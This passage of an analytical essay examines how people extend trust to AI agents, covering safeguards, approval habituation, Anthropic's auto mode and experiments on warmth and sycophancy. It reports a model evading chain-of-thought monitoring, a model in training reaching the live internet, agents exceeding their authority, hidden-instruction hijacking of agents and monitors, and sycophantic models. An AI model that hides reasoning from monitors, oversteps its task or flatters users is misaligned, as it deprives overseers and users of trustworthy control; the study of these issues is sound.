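| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 out of 100 steps right would fail at most tasks of 100 steps. The user of the travel agent needed a success rate of about 95% for delegation to be worthwhile. If a booking took 100 steps, the agent could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

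The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally hard, but real errors may cluster. Suppose an agent misreads the instruction in one task out of a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong and makes no other mistakes. It gets 99% of its steps right and also completes 99% of its tasks. One can therefore infer little about whole tasks from a success rate per step without knowing how the errors are distributed.

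Errors can also affect many users at once, because many agents run on the same model or similar ones. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. A fault that stopped every copy at once would overwhelm the employees and halt the service. The staff would see little sign of this risk in routine operation, so they might find it hard to justify the cost of preparing for it.

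An agent that can recover from mistakes is more likely to finish a long task. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, a success rate of 99% per step becomes 99.5%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. *A practical guide to building agents* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the ability to correct its own actions among an agent's core characteristics, along with the ability to stop and return control to the user, but gives no figure for how often agents succeed in correcting themselves. Repair works only for mistakes that the agent notices and can undo. An agent that took the cheesecake request for a wish to visit Japan wouldn't notice that buying the ticket was a mistake, and even if it did, it couldn't get the money back.

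Testing each kind of step separately helps find the weak ones. One early deployer, which was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But such tests can't show whether the agent will link the steps reliably or how it will cope with unanticipated events. Shavit and colleagues note that the same difficulty has slowed the introduction of self-driving cars. They see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, and they leave open what would count as "sufficient" evaluation. Manzini and colleagues left much the same question open.

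Shavit and colleagues wrote that the science of predicting a model's behaviour from its training was in its infancy, and that a developer could not guarantee to deployers and users how its model would behave. They therefore advised deployers and users to rely more on other practices, such as human approval, while testing remained immature.

### Limits, defaults and the off switch

Limits and approvals let people use an agent on weaker evidence of its reliability, as the travel agent's approval screen did. A deployer can block some actions, require the user's approval for others, such as a large financial transaction, and make the agent stop periodically until someone reauthorises it. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent that can't make purchases but can send email might get round that limit by persuading a person to buy something for it. A user who has to approve many actions quickly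 may also become a "rubber stamp", like the traveller who taps "approve" without reading. The paper raises the possibility of minimum review times but doesn't settle on a remedy.

Cautious defaults deal with what the user leaves unsaid. Users don't want to list all their preferences to get help with a cake, so the agent should assume, for example, that they would rather it didn't spend their money. It should prefer the least disruptive way of reaching the goal. It should also ask when it is unsure what the user wants, though too many questions would make it tiresome to use, and the answers may be private. Of the seven practices, this one has most to do with alignment, because it concerns what the agent does when its instructions don't cover a situation. Shavit and colleagues warn that understanding users better is not enough, since some AI systems pander to what they think a user believes.

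Being able to interrupt an agent makes trust easier to withdraw. A user should always be able to halt an agent, or one category of its actions, without the agent being able to interfere. Stopping an agent partway through a task can do harm. If the user turns it off after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, two people will turn up for a meeting that may not happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message to those two people. When an agent is stopped, any other agents it has started should stop too.

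Attributability, which means being able to trace an agent's actions to the person behind it, mainly helps people and businesses that don't know the user. An agent could carry an identifier linked to its user. An airline or bank could ask for the identifier before dealing with the agent, and would then know that it could hold somebody responsible. The paper acknowledges that criminals would have good reason to fake the identifiers, and it favours keeping them optional in many settings to avoid surveillance.

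Shavit and colleagues wrote that the seven practices together were insufficient to fully mitigate even the risks of 2023's systems. None of the seven covers attackers who hijack an agent.

### Legibility and monitoring

Shavit and colleagues discuss trust most directly under legibility, which means letting the user see what an agent does and why. Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Shavit and colleagues say that showing this reasoning lets the user spot errors, helps with debugging and "instills trust when deserved". For example, a user who read that her agent was planning a trip to Japan could stop it before it paid. They also want deployers to give users a record of the agent's actions, which slows the agent down less than asking for approval. Actions the user sees only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those she approves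 beforehand.

The words "when deserved" bring the white paper close to warranted trust, although it doesn't say what makes trust deserved. Its claim also holds only if the agent's written reasoning is what led to the action. The white paper calls the chain of thought a "convenient source of truth", but cites early work showing that models sometimes don't rely on it, so reading it could give users a false sense of security. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve this, because it will probably make up a reason. An agent that writes thousands of words per action also soon produces more than a user can read.

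Automatic monitoring is meant to address that last problem. A second AI system reads the agent's reasoning and actions and checks them against the user's goals. It can work far faster than a person, but running the same model as a monitor might double the cost, and competing companies may be tempted to save money by monitoring less. The monitor may also fail for the same reason as the agent. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks and its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in tests. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses harmful actions in 0.1% of tasks. But if hidden instructions on a web page hijack the agent, they may also hijack the monitor when it reads the same page, and that rate could be close to 1%.

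### Human likeness in a footnote

Shavit and colleagues say in a footnote that an agent need not look or behave like a person. They add that human-like features may make people more likely to see a system as an agent and may have "other implications for responsible design and deployment", but they don't say what those implications are. In the DeepMind account, by contrast, human-like design is a central concern.

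There is a good case for this division of labour, because an agent with no name, voice or personality can buy the wrong ticket as easily as a charming one, and a spending limit works on both. But several of the seven practices depend on the user, who has to decide whether to delegate, read what she approves and notice when the agent's reasoning goes wrong. If warmth makes her less inclined to check, as the DeepMind authors fear, it weakens those safeguards. Legibility might add to the problem, since a chain of thought can read like a person thinking aloud. Leaving out human-like design therefore seems fair for safeguards that work without the user, but a gap for those that need her attention. The white paper includes the question of how deployers can evaluate "the combination of agent and user", and the effects of human-like design would have fitted there.

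### The same pattern in later guides

OpenAI's practical guide of 2025 turns the white paper's approach into instructions for product and engineering teams. OpenAI advises them to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is involved, and to combine several guardrails, because one is unlikely to be enough. For sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, it recommends human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This is reliability assurance, because the oversight can end once the agent's record is good enough, but the guide doesn't specify how much confidence is required. The confidence is also that of the business running the agent, and its customers may know nothing about the agent's record.

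Google's security engineers reached a similar position in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), which requires agents to have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. They write that trust, debugging and incident response all depend on being able to see what the agent does. They think nobody can guarantee perfect alignment, so they put fixed rules outside the model. For example, a rule might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Such rules are predictable but miss context, so Google adds AI models that look for signs of attack, and supports both with testing that it calls "assurance efforts". The independent developer Simon Willison found the paper's idea of adjusting permissions to the task more sophisticated than anything he had seen before. Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework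 "aspirational" in an abstract for the same paper, so it is weak evidence of what Google's products did at the time.

The DeepMind authors work for the same corporate group, so the two accounts seem to differ more because of each document's purpose than because of which company wrote it. A security engineer has to limit the damage even if the agent's judgement fails, and can do much of that without assessing anyone's motives.

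OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) changed the emphasis slightly. It advises security teams to consider widening an agent's powers as they gain evidence that its limits work, which is evidence about the safeguards more than the agent's record. OpenAI wants those limits to hold even when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. Its example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery oversteps in the same way. OpenAI's remedy is to tie permission to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. OpenAI concludes that with such foundations in place, security teams can help users "build trust in their agents".

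### Whether people can still read the reasoning

OpenAI became less hopeful about readable reasoning in what it published during 2026. In March, it reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that the models it tested were bad at controlling what they write while they reason, and it called this reassuring. A model with little control over its written reasoning should be less able to hide a plan from a monitor.

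By September the company was reporting a change for the worse. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that the model could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and was less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests, and in other tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI now describes alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer, and says it needs ways of checking alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

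In November, Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI (2026) extended the warning to future models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how much models can work out without writing anything down, and how well models can control the reasoning they do write. Models that predict text better tend to do more unwritten reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increase it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control over written reasoning. The team calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. This matters because OpenAI treats the ability to monitor models as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

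How much of a model's reasoning people can read depends partly on developers' choices. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change to OpenAI's architecture that lets models think longer before writing each piece of text, which may leave less for a human overseer to read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Shavit and colleagues had warned in 2023 that more compressed forms of reasoning could bring "significant safety and accountability costs".

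They had also suggested examining a model's internal activity directly as an alternative, and OpenAI has since adopted this approach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring now begins with probes that look for patterns in that activity. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and human responders investigate the alerts. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These figures come from OpenAI and concern its own training runs. A user can try to read a chain of thought if the product shows it to her, but she cannot probe a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. As monitoring relies more on probes, she therefore has to rely more on the developer's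 account of what they find.

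## Permission settings in Anthropic's agents: how users extend trust in practice

OpenAI's practical guide allows a business to end human oversight once it has enough confidence in an agent. Individual users of Anthropic's agents make much the same decision by changing a setting. Anthropic sells two agents that run on its Claude models. Claude Code writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, and Claude Cowork handles office work such as submitting receipts. The settings show how far people let an agent act without approval, but not why they do so.

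### From reading files to changing them

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* described how users extend trust to Claude Code. By default, the agent could read files in the folder where the user had started it, but it had to ask before changing any code or system. Users could then give it standing permission for routine tasks they "trust Claude to handle". A programmer might let it run her tests without asking but require it to get her approval for every deletion. She is trusting it with one kind of action and can do so without forming any view of Anthropic's motives, which makes the permissions a fairly pure example of reliability assurance.

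Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes similar controls in the company's chat apps. A user can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action. For example, she can let Claude read her calendar at any time but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic acknowledges that these settings suit simple tasks better than long ones. When a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts and become the "rubber stamp" that OpenAI had warned about in its white paper.

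In Plan Mode, Claude Code studies the task, writes out what it intends to do, and asks the user to approve the whole plan. The user can edit the plan before approving it and can still interrupt once the work starts. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

A plan can't settle everything in advance. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude Cowork to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it might pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy from a shared drive. The user gets to decide on that step only if the agent recognises that it should ask.

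### Automatic approval becomes the default

During 2026, Anthropic added a mode in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic announced the mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and at launch developers had to switch it on themselves. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the usual starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

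In 2025, users who kept the default settings had to approve every change the agent made. Users who keep the defaults now see few prompts and rely on a second model from the same company, which they may never have thought about. They see fewer prompts because the company changed the defaults, not because they decided to trust the agent more. Since August, the share of sessions on automatic approval has therefore been much weaker evidence of what users think of the agent.

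Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends it for tasks where the user trusts the general direction. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

### What experienced users do

The most useful data on how users change these settings predate the switch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with about a million individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on Claude. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

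Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruption figures support it only weakly. Users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to correct it, whereas users who approve each action can refuse one, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more input. Users supplied missing technical context or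 corrections in about a third of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic calls Claude Code's stops an important kind of oversight but warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Auto mode discourages such questions, which weakens a check the company had recommended a few months earlier.

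The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later discovered the setting. People who dislike an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions with it, which would raise the share of remaining users who approve actions automatically. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Programmers can test code before they release it, so we may learn little from their habits about users who give an agent a payment card.

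### Learned calibration or habit

A user who has seen an agent do well a hundred times may reasonably check it less. She may also have stopped reading the prompts. Approval rates can't distinguish these cases. Let q be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are acceptable, and m the share of unacceptable ones that the user approves anyway. If she approves everything acceptable, then

approval rate = q + (1 − q)m.

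Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A user could reach that rate if 97% of the actions were acceptable and she rejected all the others, or if only 90% were acceptable and she approved seven in ten of the bad ones. To tell whether her trust is calibrated or she is approving out of habit, one needs to know what share of the bad actions she approves and whether that share rises as she gains experience.

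The most direct way to measure m is to plant bad actions. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the vendor was observing. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The agent's reliability can't explain that decline, because every planted command was dangerous.

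The result suggests habit or fatigue, but the 13.6% figure probably makes people look more careless than they are in their own work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and it is reasonable to read less carefully when a mistake would do little harm. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

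For *Habituation at the Gate*, a study done without Anthropic's involvement, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody has to accept before it enters the project. Across 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

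Yu and colleagues think habit best explains this pattern, because calibrated reviewers would approve more often but keep inspecting as closely. That inference seems too strong. Reviewers comment mainly when they find something to object to, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Calibrated reviewers might also sensibly spend less time on an agent that had improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality over time.

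Some approvals result from too many prompts or too little information, rather than from calibration or habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because a session could otherwise bring hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user could not make an informed decision from that prompt.

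Researchers who study developers have become wary of treating approval as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. It recommends that tools not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants future requests approved automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as a session goes on, which matches the decline among Anthropic's testers.

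A better study would follow the same users for months, plant errors at random points, and record how reliable the agent was at each stage. It could also switch some users to a less reliable model and tell them the model had changed. Users with learned calibration should then check more, particularly before actions they can't undo, whereas users acting from habit would carry on as before. No data so far include such a test. For single-command prompts, the evidence leans towards habit, mainly because of the planted commands.

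### Plans that look right

Approving one plan instead of fifty commands should reduce fatigue, and Claude Code users do seem to take plans more seriously. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, a programmer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many flawed plans users catch.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this more directly. They recruited 248 people online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an already dated OpenAI model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six starting plans contained flaws. Participants said whether they trusted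 the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome.

| Task | Starting plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly (range over the four groups) | Correct results with no user involvement | Correct results with user involvement at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
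| Alarm setting | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

Most participants trusted every plan, including the flawed ones. Letting them edit plans or check actions did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the outcome. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were clear, well organised and covered most of what the task required. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits sometimes damaged good plans, and involvement in planning lowered the success rate on the alarm task. On the Japan trip task, checking each action helped because the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, but most participants who could have corrected this still ended up with a wrong result.

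The figures for plans somewhat overstate participants' errors. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as correct only if the plan had earned the top rating. But the agent completed the credit card payment correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs despite a middling plan, so participants who trusted that plan to work were usually right. Overall, participants judged the finished execution more accurately than the plans, with 64% of their judgements correct. The experiment lasted a single session, so it didn't test whether people improve with practice. Discouragingly, participants who reported more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging the execution. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might look just as plausible.

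### What a review is worth

The travel agent shows how much depends on the quality of a review. Take the same illustrative figures as before, $20 gained from a good booking and $400 lost on a bad one, and suppose the agent books correctly 95% of the time. A user who never checks then loses $1 a booking on average. Now suppose that reviewing a booking costs her $2 worth of time, and that she catches a share c of the errors before any money is lost. Then

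average gain = 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × (1 − c) × $400 − $2 = $20c − $3.

| Share of errors she catches | Average result per booking |
|---|---|
| No review | −$1 |
| 80% | +$13 |
| 20% | +$1 |
| 5% | −$2 |

A review that catches 80% of errors turns the loss into a gain of $13, while one that catches 20% yields a gain of $1. Below 15%, she would do better to book the trip herself, and below 10%, she would do better to let the agent book without a review. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session. Their task was very different from checking an itinerary, but a similar decline would take this user from a small gain to a loss of $2 a booking. Tapping to approve without reading would cost her less than $2, but it would catch almost nothing.

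Most users don't know what share of errors they catch, because the errors they miss look like correct bookings until something goes wrong. A user might therefore keep the approval screen because it makes her feel in control, and trust the agent with more expensive trips because of a safeguard that has stopped working.

### What the company cannot yet show

Whether an automated reviewer improves on the user depends on how carefully the user was reviewing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully reviewing every action before approving it. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

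Outsiders can check little of this evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that no rigorous standard exists for comparing how well agents resist hidden malicious instructions or how reliably they signal uncertainty. It said that companies test their own systems by their own methods and that "none are independently verified". It also described its combined defences against hidden instructions as "not a guarantee". By August it had hired two outside firms to attack auto mode. None of one firm's 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded. The other firm's attacks got past the classifier 7% of the time after Anthropic had strengthened it. These tests are more independent than the company's own, but Anthropic commissioned them and published the results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission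 systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

An agent's value alignment is even harder to measure reliably, a task Anthropic called "challenging" in 2025, partly because harmful behaviour can have innocent causes as well as malign ones. For example, an agent asked to organise a user's files might delete apparent duplicates and rearrange everything because it is trying to help. The company said that transparency and human control would be particularly important until better measures existed.

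A year later, Anthropic adopted a default with fewer human approvals and fewer questions from the agent. It can reasonably argue that the approvals it removed were catching very little. But Anthropic developed both the agent and the classifier that replaced those approvals. The classifier may well stop the agent from deleting the wrong files, but it gives the user no independent evidence of whose interests Anthropic is serving.

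## Experiments on human-like design and misplaced trust

Habit can lead a user to check an agent less than she should. The DeepMind authors feared that human-like design would have a similar effect, and researchers have tested parts of this concern on several thousand people. The concern includes three possibilities, each of which needs different evidence: human-like cues, such as a voice or a warm manner, might raise trust; they might raise it beyond what the system deserves; and training a model to seem warm might make it less accurate.

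Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right with probability t, and it is right with probability p. She over-trusts it by t − p. A pleasant voice could widen this gap by raising t, and training for warmth could widen it by lowering p. So even if warmth leaves users' trust unchanged, it may do harm by making the answers less accurate.

Most of the experiments measure stated trust, which participants report on a scale. A few measure behaviour, such as whether participants follow a system's advice or stake money on it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that stated trust and behaviour can diverge.

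### Training models to be warmer

The evidence is strongest on training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts the same. They trained the models on the rewritten answers, then compared each warm model with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

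The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, which is large given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which probably apply to particular models and conditions, since they are well above the average.

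The gap grew when users said something about themselves. When a message expressed sadness, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals, but when it expressed deference to the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." All the models did worse on these, but the warm ones made 11 points more errors than the originals and were about 40% more likely to endorse the false belief. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

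Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference, because adjusting for length only reduced the average rise from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Accuracy also tended to fall when the team instructed the original models to be warm instead of training them, but by less and not as consistently.

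These controls are fairly convincing evidence that the warm training caused the errors. It is less clear that friendliness was the harmful part. The training examples included validating language, so the models may have learned to validate whatever the user says, which is close to sycophancy. The five models also date from 2024, and large developers may use more sophisticated training. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm causes such errors. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

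The finding also matters for reliability assurance, because a developer that relied on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics would have concluded that making the models warmer was harmless. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on those tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

### Whether human-like cues raise trust

Ibrahim and colleagues tested only models. The largest recent experiment on users found that human-like design did not raise trust overall. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The participants were in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and all knew they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version of the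 chatbot had a human name and emoji, wrote informally at varying speeds, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest version had a robot emoji and kept to a neutral, factual tone.

The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot and had them play a trust game with it. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A player should send a lot if they expect a fair return and nothing if they expect the chatbot to keep everything.

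As intended, participants rated the human-like version as more human-like, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They also engaged with it more, by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the amounts they sent in the trust game differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Stated trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

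Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use the DeepMind account to explain this. Participants saw the chatbot as more human but not as more competent or closer to their own goals, and justified trust depends on those last two judgements. This finding counts against the concern in the DeepMind paper that users will take friendliness as a sign of alignment, at least in a short chat about food.

The null result should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, which could easily have cancelled any impression of good will. People may also respond differently to a friendly manner when they want medical or financial advice, or after months of use. The team wrote an analysis plan in advance but, because of an upload error, did not register it before collecting data. All four authors worked for Google or did the work while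 at Google Research, although they state that the company had no role in the study.

The overall average also hides differences between countries. Human-like design raised stated trust among Brazilians, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the human-like name and style but not the extra warmth. These results are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country, but they suggest that a design tested in one country may not have the same effect in another.

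Earlier experiments on single cues found similarly uneven effects. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed American adults the same prepared answers to 20 questions, with or without a computer-generated voice, introduced by either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". People rated the answers as more accurate when they heard the voice. The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system overall, and neither generally changed whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison across four generations, and an abstract from Google Research reports that voice had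 the same effect and "I" had no general effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie (2024) varied only the product description and found no overall difference in trust between human-like and plain wording.

| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Effect on trust | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 2,400 in six countries | Name, emoji, style, timing and warmth | None overall (0.002 standard deviations in the trust game) | Stated trust and money staked |
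| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | 2,165 in the US | Voice; "I" or "the system" | Voice raised perceived accuracy but not overall trustworthiness | Stated |
| Cohn and colleagues (2026) | 1,530 in the US | Voice; "I" or "the system" | Voice raised perceived accuracy | Stated |
| Inie | 954 | Wording of a product description | None overall | Stated |

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) did find, across more than 2,000 interactions with language models, that warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand what the user is thinking) predicted trust. But two impressions can be linked without one causing the other. In the 2024 voice experiment, people who found the system more human-like also found it more trustworthy, yet adding a voice made it seem more human without changing its overall trustworthiness rating.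 Some people may like a system and so rate it highly on everything.

The evidence that human-like cues raise trust in general is therefore weak. There is better evidence that a voice affects perceived accuracy, but participants in those experiments did not have to act on the answers.

### Whether the extra trust is deserved

Even when a cue raises trust, it may not cause over-trust. In the voice experiments, the answers were identical with and without the voice, so better answers can't explain the higher ratings. But if listeners had initially been too sceptical, the voice would have brought their trust closer to what the answers warranted.

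Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to a proper test by measuring both how accurate an assistant was and how much people trusted it. They created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. They tested each version on neutral questions and on questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

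| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure | Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the first two columns of figures can't be compared with each other. Within each column, the four versions had about the same amount of knowledge but differed greatly in whether their answers stayed within it.

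Two hundred people then discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of the versions. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the version without special instructions, possibly because that version was already quite agreeable. On one test, it agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

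Participants who trusted the accuracy-first version less weren't clearly mistaken. The topics were matters of opinion, so they never saw it keep a correct answer that another version would have abandoned. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. The experiment does show that people can report less trust in a more reliable assistant.

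In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An automated grader's quality scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, although the task may have been too easy to reveal an advantage for the accuracy-first version.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a clearer preference for models that agree with the user. Participants trusted a sycophantic model more, both to perform well and to be moral, even though it harmed their judgement. In the DeepMind account's terms, agreement seems to have raised both competence trust and alignment trust. Participants also said they would be more likely to return to the model, though these measures are again self-reported.

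Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. Take an invented case. A traveller thinks an airline's flights are late half the time, and the only alternative she considers is that they are late a fifth of the time, which is the truth. She asks for ten examples. An agreeable assistant picks five late flights and five punctual ones, and she updates by

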